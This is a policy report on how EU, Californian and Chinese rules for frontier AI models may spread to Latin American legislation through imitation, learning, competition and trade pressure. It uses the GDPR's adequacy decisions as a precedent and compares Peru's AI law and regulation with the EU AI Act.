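# How frontier AI rules spread to Latin America through imitation and trade pressure

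## Frontier AI rules and the ways laws travel between countries

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, and the best-known law that covers them comes from the European Union. Latin American countries have no frontier developer, but several of their legislatures are writing AI laws. Foreign rules enter those laws through imitation, when a drafting committee copies a statute it admires, or through trade pressure, when a trading partner offers market access or threatens tariffs. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI middle-powers" for countries that host no frontier developer but whose markets or regional influence give them some leverage over how companies deploy the models. Its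 examples include Brazil and Chile.

### Rules on models and rules on uses

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks and be part of many products. Frontier models are the most capable of these models. People rarely use a model on its own. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the EU's AI law, a model becomes an "AI system" only when someone adds components such as a user interface. The same model may be part of a chatbot, a hiring tool and a program that scores loan applicants.

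Lawmakers can regulate AI by use or by model. A use-level rule imposes duties for a particular use of AI, such as hiring or credit scoring, whatever the underlying model. A model-level rule imposes duties on a model's developer because of what the model can do, such as a duty to test it for dangerous abilities.

If a bank in Lima uses a general-purpose model to decide on loans, a use-level rule might require it to check its decisions for discrimination and let customers appeal to a human. These measures would not show whether the same model can help someone write malware. Schwab and colleagues argue that training fixes a model's capabilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application shows them all. In their example, a model's ability to produce sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, while the harm can occur wherever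 people can reach the model.

Most countries in their sample have nonetheless regulated uses. Across twenty jurisdictions, prohibitions on what somebody does with a system outnumbered prohibitions on what a system can do by nearly four to one. As of 30 July 2026, only the EU among the twenty placed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. (The United States and China fall outside the sample.)

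Analysts disagree about whether countries without a frontier developer should attempt model-level rules at all. Schwab and colleagues describe the policy analyst Anton Leicht's argument that such countries cannot realistically constrain frontier development and should concentrate on how companies deploy AI. They reply that duties on deployment cannot easily replace duties on development. The two positions are closer than they look because Leicht's argument is about power, and a small country may well lack the power to enforce duties on developers even if that is where the duties belong.

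### The EU AI Act in late 2026

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains both kinds of rule. Its use-level rules sort AI into risk tiers. The Act prohibits some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring and most systems that detect employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems, such as some used in law enforcement or border control, need risk management, activity logs, good data and human oversight before they go on the market. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure requirements. The Act places no obligations on other systems, which the European Commission notes were estimated at the drafting stage to make up 85% of the total.

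The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Every provider of such a model must keep documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers must do more if their models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

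Which models belong in that group depends on *Article 51*, as the European Commission publishes it. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. For a sense of scale, ten thousand chips that each sustain a thousand trillion operations per second would pass that mark in under twelve days. The presumption works in a provider's favour or against it, depending on the evidence:

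- A provider above the line can contest the label by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).
- The Commission can designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts.

The Commission must also amend the number when technology makes it outdated. *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's site, gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons.

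*Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, imposes four duties on providers of these models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office (the European Commission's unit for AI), and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Article 55 does not specify when the evaluation must happen, but *Recital 114*, available on the Commission's site, calls for evaluation of the model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but impose no duties, so a foreign drafter who copies only the articles will leave out the call for evaluation before release.

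A Code of Practice sets out the details of good practice. Until a formal European standard exists, providers may follow the Code to show that they comply with Article 55. Those that decline must convince the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta and DeepSeek are not listed.

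In July 2026 the EU revised the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, and gave the AI Office wider authority over systems whose provider is in the same corporate group as the underlying model's maker. It left the 10^25 presumption unchanged.

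The Act's model-level duties already apply in Europe, but its use-level duties for high-risk systems, which Latin American bills have mostly drawn on, do not yet. The Commission has been able to enforce the model-level duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It can also restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

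It is unclear how far these powers reach in practice. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers still partly define "frontier" and "safe" by their own criteria, and that they need not disclose choices such as when to stop testing. If this is right, a country that copies the Act also comes to depend on providers' judgement, but lacks the AI Office's staff to question it.

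### The American and Chinese models

California enacted Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure (the ten thousand chips would need almost four months to perform that many). Its duties depend on the terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Citing a comparison by Gomez and others, Schwab and colleagues report that neither term has a direct counterpart in EU law. The same comparison found gaps in reporting. Developers need not report near misses, and nobody adds up related incidents that are each too small to count.

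California's SB 53 works mainly through disclosure and does not prescribe any particular test. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk.

Congress has passed nothing comparable, and the federal government relies on voluntary arrangements with frontier developers. Older federal guidance is voluntary too. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) describes the risk management framework that NIST, the US standards agency, issued in 2023, as well as bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration that regulate AI within their own fields. A foreign legislature therefore has no federal statute on frontier models to copy. Washington influences other governments more by objecting to their rules. As early as March 2025,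 *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) pointed to a presidential action that pushed back against EU rules as "unfair".

China regulates by type of service. Since 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have had to file details of them with the internet regulator. Interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023. Al-Maamari describes duties to keep output in line with "Core Socialist Values" and to monitor it in real time. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. These duties cover services for the public and their output, and none depends on a computing threshold. A government that wants more control over online content could borrow a good deal from them, but they would be less useful to one worried about a model's ability to help build weapons.

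Writers often sort AI regulation into three types: a market-driven American model, a state-centred Chinese one and a rights-based European one. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, traces this scheme to the legal scholar Anu Bradford. The scheme is useful but slightly misleading for frontier models, because California's law and the EU's systemic-risk rules both single out models by training compute and both target severe harm. In these respects, they resemble each other more than either resembles other rules of its own type.

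### Four mechanisms of diffusion

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's choice of a rule changes the chance that another adopts it. Similar laws alone do not prove diffusion, since two countries may independently pass the same ban after the same scandal.

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), the political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied how the 675 largest American cities adopted smoking restrictions between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence for four mechanisms: learning, economic competition, imitation and coercion. The effect of imitation was the shortest-lived.

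A government learns when it adopts a rule because experience elsewhere suggests that the rule works. It imitates when it adopts a rule because it respects the source or has the text available, without a reward or threat. It competes when it acts because its rivals for trade or investment have acted, which can make rules stricter or looser. Under coercion, a more powerful government changes the consequences of refusing. Trade pressure is the use of tariffs, trade agreements or market access to make a government adopt, change or drop a rule. It is a form of coercion, though the term is used somewhat loosely here because a trade agreement may offer a reward that the weaker government is glad to have.

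Real motives do not fit these categories neatly. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) gave four reasons why other states might adopt EU-like AI rules. States may expect the rules to be good and to suit their own aims. The EU may promote its approach in international bodies. A matching local law costs less if companies already comply with the EU's rules. And the EU may reward adoption, for instance through trade rules. The last reason is coercion in the broad sense, and the one about companies is closest to competition. Expecting the rules to be good could be learning or imitation, depending on whether anyone has checked that they are. The EU's AI Act was still a draft when the paper was written, so no one could yet check how well it worked.

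Crum gives learning the largest role in spreading AI rules. In the theory of "experimentalist governance", there is no single rule-setter, and regulators facing the same uncertainty watch each other's results, copy selectively and sometimes change their own rules in return. Crum thinks this describes AI better than the view that Brussels writes the rules and others follow, partly because the EU's AI Act leaves so much to later procedure. Crum based this forecast on the nature of the technology and the text of the law, and made it in 2025, before Europe had enforced the Act's rules for AI models.

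### The Brussels effect

Bradford's "Brussels effect" began as a theory about companies. It explains why a firm might obey EU rules in countries that do not require it to. Almada lists five conditions:

1. The EU market is large enough that companies want to sell there.
2. The EU has the capacity to write rules and impose them.
3. Its rules are strict enough that a company meeting them will probably satisfy other countries too.
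4. The target is inelastic.
5. The product is non-divisible, so that a separate version for Europe would be impossible or too expensive.

Almada and Crum interpret the fourth condition differently. Almada takes "inelastic" to mean that regulation does not much change demand for the product, while Crum takes it to mean that producers cannot easily move their business away from the regulating market. On Crum's reading, a developer that withheld a model from Europe would be a problem for the theory even if European customers still badly wanted the model.

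When the conditions hold, companies apply EU rules everywhere, which is the de facto effect. Those companies may then press other governments to legislate the same rules so that local competitors bear the same costs. This is one way to reach a de jure effect, in which other states write EU rules into their own law. Whether AI companies apply EU rules everywhere is contested, since a developer can sell one model worldwide and vary only the paperwork.

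Almada observes that people now use "Brussels effect" for almost any European influence on foreign law. Used this loosely, the term describes a result without identifying its cause. A Latin American statute might resemble the AI Act because of imitation, company lobbying or a clause in a trade agreement. The Brussels effect is also distinct from the Act's direct reach. The Act covers a provider anywhere in the world if people in the EU use its system's output, so a firm in Bogotá may have to follow European rules even if Colombia adopts no similar law.

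Almada expected the AI Act to have less influence than the EU's data protection law. Many countries lack the expertise to administer its rules on high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and companies can lobby for or against it. Siegmann and Anderljung were more optimistic, but they were assessing a draft without specific rules for general-purpose models. They were most confident about the rules for high-risk systems, and the EU has since postponed the duties for those systems.

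### Telling the routes apart

Each mechanism should leave something different behind in drafts, hearings and correspondence. None of the traces is conclusive alone.

| Mechanism | Trace to look for | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Reports or hearings that discuss results abroad; changes to the foreign text where it worked badly | Politicians cite foreign experience for choices they have already made |
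| Imitation | Shared wording, structure and numbers, including parts with no local function | Both texts may draw on a third, as the AI Act did with the OECD's definition of an AI system |
| Competition | Timing that follows a rival's move; arguments about investment in the debate | Companies raise investment against nearly any rule |
| Coercion | A dated threat, offer or treaty clause, followed by a change in the bill | Private pressure leaves little paper, and the government may have wanted the change anyway |

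Suppose a Latin American country adopts a rule that nobody may offer a frontier model to the public until its developer has tested it for dangerous abilities and recorded the results.

If a country adopts the duty by learning from Europe, the responsible ministry has probably waited and asked the AI Office what evaluations found and whether testing before release caught problems that later checks would have missed. The resulting text differs from the European one where that makes sense. For example, it might accept the test records a developer has already prepared for Brussels, because the country has no laboratory to repeat the work. A bill's date helps show what its drafters could have learned from. A bill finished before August 2026 cannot rest on the results of EU enforcement, because there were none, although it could draw on developers' published tests.

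Imitation would be quicker, and it would show in the bill's text. The bill would contain the four duties of Article 55 in the same order and a threshold of 10^25 operations, perhaps without giving anyone the power to update it. It might require "standardised protocols" that no local body is responsible for writing. If the drafters worked from the articles alone, the evaluation duty might not mention release. A stray reference to risks at "Union level" would be almost conclusive evidence of copying.

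Competition could lead a country to adopt the testing duty if a neighbour had adopted it first and begun to attract companies that wanted a reputation for safety. Developers that already test for the European market might also ask for the duty, to burden rivals that do not. In that case, the bill would probably exempt companies that have complied elsewhere, and earlier company submissions would contain the same proposal. Competition could just as well weaken the duty. If the neighbour courted data centres by promising light rules, legislators might make the binding test voluntary, citing investment.

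Coercion could take the form of a trade agreement that gives local technology firms better access to a large market on condition that the country requires testing. The requirement would appear in the bill after the agreement was signed, in similar language, and support for it would fade if the other side suspended the deal. Trade pressure can also remove a requirement, as when an early draft includes it, a foreign trade office complains or threatens tariffs, and the next draft omits it. The final statute would not show that change, so researchers have to check the drafts too. A single bill can show both imitation and trade pressure if one version copies a testing article from Europe and the next drops it under American pressure.

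## How European data protection law reached Latin America

Data protection law offers a test of these mechanisms, because Latin American countries have been copying it from Europe since the 1990s. Europe's current law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), replaced a 1995 directive and has governed how organisations collect and use personal data since May 2018. Those who expect the EU AI Act to spread cite the GDPR as the precedent. Sceptics also cite it, because the EU rewards countries that match its privacy rules. The reward is an adequacy decision, a finding that a country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely from the EU.

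### How a country gets an adequacy decision

EU law restricts the export of personal data so that companies cannot escape its rules by moving files abroad. Suppose a hospital in Lisbon wants a company in Recife to process its patient records. If Brazil has an adequacy decision, the hospital can send the records without further authorisation. Otherwise, it needs another safeguard, typically a contract that gives patients enforceable rights, or must rely on a narrow exception.

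Brazil is the latest country in the region to go through the procedure, which has five steps:

1. The Commission opens a case. The GDPR gives no country a right to a decision, and the Commission usually starts after talks with a government that wants one.
2. The Commission examines the country's law and practice and publishes a draft. Brazil's appeared on 5 September 2025.
3. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives an opinion. It did so for Brazil on 4 November 2025.
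4. Representatives of the member states vote on the draft.
5. The Commission adopts the decision. It adopted Brazil's on 26 January 2026, and the decision took effect two days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission implementing decision on the adequate level of protection of personal data*.

The test is whether the country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026), which covers Brazil, has more than two hundred numbered paragraphs of findings on the duties of companies that receive data, supervision and enforcement, and police and intelligence services' access to data. A country may use different legal means from the EU's if they work in practice, and the Commission does not require a "point-to-point replication" of European rules. By the same logic, a country that copied the GDPR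 exactly but did not enforce it should fail the test.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025) found Brazil's rules closely aligned with the GDPR and asked for clarification on several points. Most of these concerned government access to data, according to MediaLaws' *Brazil and EU mutual adequacy decisions*. For instance, the Board asked what "national security" means in Brazilian law and how agencies in the intelligence system share data with one another.

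A country can lose its adequacy status. The Commission will review its decision on Brazil after four years, and it can amend, suspend or repeal any adequacy decision if protection declines. The EU's Court of Justice can also strike one down. In 2015 it struck down the decision that covered many data transfers to the United States, in a case brought by the Austrian activist Max Schrems.

Brazil issued its own adequacy decision for the EU, also on 26 January 2026. The law firm Kennedys, in *EU - Brazil adequacy decisions*, describes the two decisions as coordinated but legally separate. Brazil could do this because its data protection law also has an adequacy procedure, which it copied from the EU along with the rules.

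### The order of adoption

Latin America had its own reasons to want privacy law. Authoritarian governments had secretly gathered information on citizens. In response, several later constitutions, beginning with Brazil's in 1988, established *habeas data*, a right to see and correct the records that others hold about you. *The Rise of AI Authorities* (Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto, 2026) treats this history and the influence of European law as intertwined causes.

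They also give the dates of the region's main data protection statutes, which the table lists beside each country's standing in Europe. Convention 108 is a data protection treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU.

| Country | First general law | EU adequacy decision | Convention 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 1999 | None | Not a party |
| Argentina | 2000 | 2003 | Party |
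| Paraguay | 2000 | None | Not a party |
| Uruguay | 2008 | 2012 | Party |
| Mexico | 2010 | None | Party |
| Costa Rica | 2011 | None | Not a party |
| Peru | 2011 | None | Not a party |
| Colombia | 2012 | None | Not a party |
| Nicaragua | 2012 | None | Not a party |
| Brazil | 2018 | 2026 | Observer |
| Ecuador | 2021 | None | Not a party |

Argentina waited three years for its adequacy decision, Uruguay four and Brazil more than seven. Uruguay already had adequacy but could lose it when it amended its law in 2018 to add core elements of the GDPR. Chile rewrote almost all of its 1999 law in 2024 through Law 21.719.

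Brazil enacted its Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD) on 14 August 2018, less than three months after the GDPR began to apply, so its legislators could not have learned much from the GDPR's results. They could draw on two decades of European experience with the 1995 directive, from which much of the GDPR carries over. But the GDPR's new provisions, such as the right to move personal data from one service to another, had almost no track record when Brazil copied them.

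### What Brazil and Chile kept and changed

The LGPD follows the GDPR in its scope, definitions and principles. It covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Brazil. Like the GDPR, it separates the "controller", which makes decisions about personal data, from the "processor", which handles the data on the controller's instructions. *What Brazils Adequacy Status Will Mean For EU Data Flow* (Baladi, Lukic and Hubert, 2026) lists similar rights in both laws to access, correct, delete and transfer one's data.

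The differences are in the details:

- The GDPR obliges an organisation to assess the impact of high-risk processing in advance. The LGPD contains no clear duty of this kind. It lets the regulator request an assessment, and the regulator's guidance recommends one.
- Under the GDPR, people subject to a significant automated decision can ask for human intervention. Article 20 of the LGPD lets them request a review but does not mention a human. It also lets the regulator audit automated processing for discrimination.
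- The LGPD lets organisations withhold some information on grounds of "commercial and industrial secrecy". The EDPB asked the Commission to watch how this affects individuals and the regulator's own powers.
- The LGPD forbids passing health research data to third parties under any circumstances, a flatter ban than any in the GDPR.
- LGPD fines stop at 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil and at 50 million reais per violation. GDPR fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover.

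On balance, the changes make the Brazilian law easier on companies, especially very large ones, though the audit power and the health data ban make it stricter. None of them prevented an adequacy decision. Article 20 is also one of Brazil's first use-level rules for AI, since it covers automated credit scoring and similar profiling.

Chile's Law 21.719 also follows the GDPR closely, according to *Ley 21.719 Proteccion de Datos Personales*, a guide from Advantage Austria, the Austrian trade promotion agency. The official text in the Diario Oficial (2024) extends the law to foreign organisations that offer goods or services to people in Chile, even for free. A free chatbot run from California could therefore fall under it. Fines can reach 20,000 UTM, an inflation-indexed tax unit, according to *Los avances que traerá la nueva Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2025) from ANCI, Chile's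 cybersecurity agency. The law also creates a data protection agency, whereas the previous law provided for no regulator and no administrative penalties.

### The Ibero-American network and Convention 108

Spain did much to bring European data protection law to Latin America. The Ibero-American Data Protection Network, founded in 2003, has its permanent secretariat in Spain and issues standards and recommendations that Latin American governments can adopt. In June 2017, at a meeting in Santiago, it approved its Standards for Personal Data Protection. Saverino and colleagues describe them as a reference for countries with no data protection law and for those updating an old one. The preamble cites Convention 108 and uses the GDPR as a benchmark, although the GDPR only began to apply eleven months later.

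A small ministry could start from a text in Spanish that already used European concepts, and foreign regulators were available to explain them. The network could not open European data flows to anyone, so its influence came almost entirely through imitation, with some learning from the regulators who had applied the older European rules.

Convention 108, which dates from 1981, was the first binding international treaty on data protection. Countries outside Europe can join, and Mexico, Argentina and Uruguay have done so. Argentina and Uruguay have also signed the updated version, Convention 108+. Membership does not entitle a country to adequacy, but under the GDPR's recitals, the Commission should take it into account. A government could therefore join out of conviction, as a step towards adequacy, or for both reasons.

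### Did the reward drive the copying?

If the prospect of adequacy was the main cause, countries that never sought it should not have copied European law. Eight of the eleven countries in the table have no adequacy decision, but that does not show that the prospect was unimportant to them. Their governments may have copied the law in hope of a decision and then failed to get one, or given up before asking.

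Chile offers a cleaner test because it legislated on data protection twice. Saverino and colleagues, citing earlier research by Pablo Viollier, report that the EU's 1995 directive played no discernible role in the debates on Chile's 1999 law. That law derived from a 1992 Spanish statute, which predates the directive and its rules on adequacy. Chile thus copied a European law with no sign that it expected a European reward. By 2024 the government was explicit about the reward, saying on its website that the new law would allow the Commission to declare Chile adequate, according to datenschutz notizen's *Chile approves new data protection law*.

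The earlier law, passed without the prospect of an adequacy decision, created no regulator and no administrative fines, while the later law, passed with that prospect, created both. The comparison is imperfect because the laws are 25 years apart and the European model became stricter in that time. Still, it fits a plausible account in which imitation explains the text and the prospect of adequacy helps explain the institutions. Definitions and rights are easy to copy, but an independent regulator costs money and can embarrass the government that funds it, so a government has more reason to create one when someone abroad will check.

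Brazil's history supports the same conclusion. Brazil created its regulator, the Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), by legislation in 2019, after the LGPD had passed, although Baladi, Lukic and Hubert date it to the LGPD. The ANPD became independent in 2022 and gained the same status as Brazil's other regulatory agencies in September 2025, the month the Commission published its draft decision. Baladi and colleagues say that this institutional framework was critical to the Commission's assessment. The timing does not prove that Brazil strengthened the ANPD for Europe's sake, because it may have had domestic reasons for doing so.

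Company behaviour explains less of the GDPR's spread. Greenleaf argues in *EU AI Act* that foreign legislatures emulated the GDPR directly, rather than adopting it through Bradford's de facto Brussels effect. Vagelis Papakonstantinou and Paul De Hert, whom Saverino and colleagues cite, call this habit "GDPR mimesis". In their view, the GDPR so dominates the field that legislators feel compelled to adopt its approach when they regulate other digital technologies. This habit could spread AI rules even where countries get no reward for adopting them.

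### Enforcement after adoption

Chile has had a data protection law for 27 years but still has no working regulator. Law 21.719 allowed about two years for preparation and was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. Candidates for the regulator's board need approval from two-thirds of the Senate, which rejected the nominees in May 2026, as Advantage Austria reports. On 1 September the government proposed delaying the law by one year. Its bill would also enlarge the board from three members to five and treat nominees as approved if the Senate did not respond by a deadline, according to the law firm Carey's *Government submits bill postponing by one year the entry into force* (2026). Under the bill, the regulator could penalise any organisation with only a written reprimand during the first year of enforcement, an option previously limited to smaller firms.

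The delay met little resistance in Congress. The Senate's constitution committee backed the bill unanimously in October (Senado de Chile, *Protección de datos personales*, 2026). In mid-November, less than two weeks before the law was due to take effect, Congress postponed it to 15 October 2027. *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (24 Horas, 2026) gives the missing agency as one reason. The government expects the agency to settle how it will apply the law before the new date (El Mostrador, *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales*, 2026).

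In Cooperativa's *Experto criticó retraso de Ley de Datos* (2026), Marcelo Drago, who heads Chile's association of data protection professionals, blamed the delay on the state's lack of preparation. He said that the agency should have existed since May and that the delay favours companies that did not prepare over those that did. The prospect of adequacy may have helped persuade Chile to legislate for an agency, but Chile did not appoint the agency's board on time.

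Brazil's regulator has been more active, though its first fine, in 2023, was only 14,400 reais, against a small telemarketing company. Its best-known AI case came in July 2024, when it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI models. It lifted the order about two months later, after Meta agreed to inform users better and make it easier to object. The regulator had applied a privacy law modelled on Europe's to the training of a general-purpose model, but the dispute concerned Meta's use of people's data rather than the model's capabilities.

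A data protection authority can also lose its independence. Mexico abolished its autonomous authority in 2025 and gave the work to a government ministry. Mexico belongs to Convention 108, but it had no EU adequacy decision that the EU could suspend in response.

Saverino and colleagues expect AI laws to follow the same pattern as the region's recent data protection reforms, in which governments adopt broad statutes inspired by Europe and then adapt them to tight budgets and limited institutional capacity.

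### What carries over to AI

The people and habits that spread data protection law are still in place. Legislators have a regional network to consult and statutes that already cover automated decisions, and some countries have a regulator that could also take on AI. The EU can also train foreign regulators and support new institutions, which Almada counts among its gentler means of influence.

The AI Act, however, has no equivalent of the adequacy decision. It places duties on companies and their products regardless of the AI law in a company's home country. If Chile copies the Act, a Chilean firm that sells high-risk hiring software in Germany will not find it easier to enter the European market and may have to satisfy two regulators. The closest provision in the Act allows the EU to make agreements that let foreign bodies carry out its product assessments. Such an agreement could save an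 exporter some trouble, but it depends on the assessors' competence and would not require Chile to have an AI law.

The AI Act has no equivalent of the adequacy decisions that give Latin American governments a reason to copy EU data protection law and a stronger reason to enforce it. The EU will therefore not assess whether a Latin American AI regulator is independent, or check again four years later. If Chile's experience with privacy law is a guide, imitation alone will tend to produce AI laws with European definitions and weak supervision. The EU could still set conditions in trade agreements, but it would have to negotiate them with each country.

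The AI Act also has more rivals than the GDPR had. Almada points to South Korea's AI law and a Japanese bill, which both focus on innovation and omit some of the EU's stricter requirements. Legislators who want digital sovereignty may avoid the European model on principle.

Data protection law gave regulators little of the expertise they need to assess frontier models. The ANPD could assess much of the Meta case by reading a privacy notice and trying an opt-out form. But to find out whether a model can help carry out a cyberattack, a regulator needs access to the model and staff who know how to test it.

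## What the region's AI laws and bills copy

Latin American AI bills cover many of the same topics as the EU AI Act, but they could do so without copying it, since any legislature worried about discrimination might decide on its own to regulate hiring software and credit scoring. The evidence of copying is stronger when drafters name foreign sources, or when a bill repeats foreign wording or lists items in the same order as a foreign text.

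The main bills in Brazil and Chile cite the EU's AI Act, according to *Latin America and the Caribbean*, a review of 80 laws, bills and strategies by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation. But citations don't always show where a bill's rules come from. *AI Regulation in Latin America*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes bills that cite the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, yet sort AI into risk tiers, which neither of those documents does.

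Peru's 2025 AI regulation, *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM* (Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, 2025), contains foreign wording. It generally uses *persona natural*, the normal term in Peruvian law, for a human being. But it uses *persona física* in three provisions: a ban on predicting crime from someone's personality, an exception to that ban, and a clause on software that infers emotions at work or school. The official Spanish version of the EU's AI Act (Unión Europea, 2024) uses the same term, and each of the three provisions has a close match in the Act.

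Peru's regulation lists the same four high-risk uses of AI in education as Annex III of the EU AI Act, in the same order, which suggests copying. The four uses are deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education a person should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour in exams.

Two laws may have similar wording because both drew on an earlier text, so a researcher must also check for a common source. The EU, for example, based its definition of an "AI system" on that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD's 2023 version has one sentence on what a system does with its inputs and a second on how systems vary in autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. The EU merged the two sentences and moved autonomy to the front. Peru's regulation keeps the two sentences in their original order, so its definition probably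 came from the OECD, although nearly every idea in it also appears in the European text.

No published study seems to have measured how much text the region's AI bills share with the AI Act or with one another. CNTI's judgment that risk classes in seven countries were "most likely borrowed or adapted" from the Act is based on reading alone. To measure the overlap, researchers would need the Spanish and Portuguese versions of both the European Commission's 2021 proposal and the final Act, since a bill from 2023 can only have copied a draft. They would count long runs of shared words in every version of each bill and compare the result with the overlap between unrelated statutes, which share legal boilerplate. They would still have to look for paraphrases by hand.

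Such a study should also treat neighbouring countries as possible sources. A 2025 bill in Paraguay has essentially the same title as Peru's 2023 law on promoting AI for economic and social development. If the Paraguayan text also contains European ideas, they may have come through Peru's law.

### 193 initiatives in thirteen countries

*Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam* (Fernández de Córdova, Forero and colleagues, 2025) counted 193 AI initiatives that thirteen Latin American legislatures received between January 2021 and mid-September 2025. Argentina (49) and Mexico (48) accounted for about half. Peru had 34, Brazil 21, Chile 14 and Colombia 13, and the other seven countries had 14 together. The count excludes at least 29 bills that legislatures had shelved.

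The totals are somewhat unreliable. The same report gives the number of initiatives that had become law as nine in one passage and five in another, and its chapter on Mexico counts more than 100 initiatives since 2024. Whichever figures are right, very few bills had passed.

Most of the 193 initiatives could not have copied the AI Act's overall design, because only 37 propose a general legal framework for AI. Fernández de Córdova and colleagues find that many of those 37 draw directly on the Act. The largest group, with 40 initiatives, deals with crimes such as sexual deepfakes and impersonation. Another 25 set up public bodies or policies.

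Researchers at the consultancy Niubox classify 114 initiatives as mainly restrictive, 51 as mainly promotional and 28 as mixed. They call this a regional "technopanic". The term seems too strong, because their restrictive category includes bills that raise the penalty for fraud with AI, even if those bills place no obligations on AI developers.

The Future of Privacy Forum examined bills in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico and the draft of Peru's regulation. All six use a risk-based approach, apparently influenced at least partly by the EU AI Act. All but Mexico's expressly ban some AI systems. They differ more in who would enforce them. Brazil's bill would give the coordinating role to the country's data protection authority, while Colombia's would give it to the science ministry.

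The bills agree partly because of how the Future of Privacy Forum chose them. It selected bills that regulate AI in general, resemble more advanced proposals in the region, or have more political support, and selecting for resemblance tends to produce agreement. The comparison is good evidence of what the region's comprehensive bills contain, but not of how common such bills are.

Since these counts, Peru's AI regulation has moved from draft to law, taking effect on 22 January 2026, according to the law firm Osterling's *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). Peru has also approved a national AI strategy for 2026–2030, according to the OECD's *Ley N. 31814, Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial*. In June 2026, *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2026), from CELE, a centre for free expression at the University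 of Palermo in Argentina, found general bills still pending everywhere else in the region except El Salvador, which had a law but no detailed rules for applying it.

### Peru's 2023 law

Peru passed the region's first general AI law in 2023. The Congreso de la República's *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023), or Law 31814, sets out six principles and four definitions, and names the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation as the national authority. It lists no risky uses and sets no penalties. One principle promotes a "risk-based" approach without explaining what that involves.

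The law's main foreign source was the OECD. It defines an AI system in a near-translation of the OECD's 2019 definition, with "machine-based" changed to "electronic-mechanical". It defines artificial intelligence itself as a general-purpose technology with the potential to improve people's welfare, contribute to sustainable global economic activity, increase innovation and help respond to key global challenges. These phrases come from the preamble to the OECD's recommendation on AI, where they explain why governments should care about the technology. They are useless as a legal definition because they would describe electricity equally well, and their inclusion anyway suggests imitation.

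The law gave the government 90 working days to issue a regulation. The government took more than two years, during which the EU finished the AI Act.

### Peru's 2025 regulation beside the AI Act

The AI Act bans the practices listed in Article 5. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is part of certain products that already need safety checks, or if its use appears in Annex III, with some exemptions for minor tasks. Peru's regulation lists banned uses in Article 23 and high-risk uses in Article 24. The table compares Peru's lists with the European lists as the EU adopted them in 2024.

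| Use | Peru | AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities | Banned | Banned if significant harm is likely (Art. 5) | Altered: no harm requirement |
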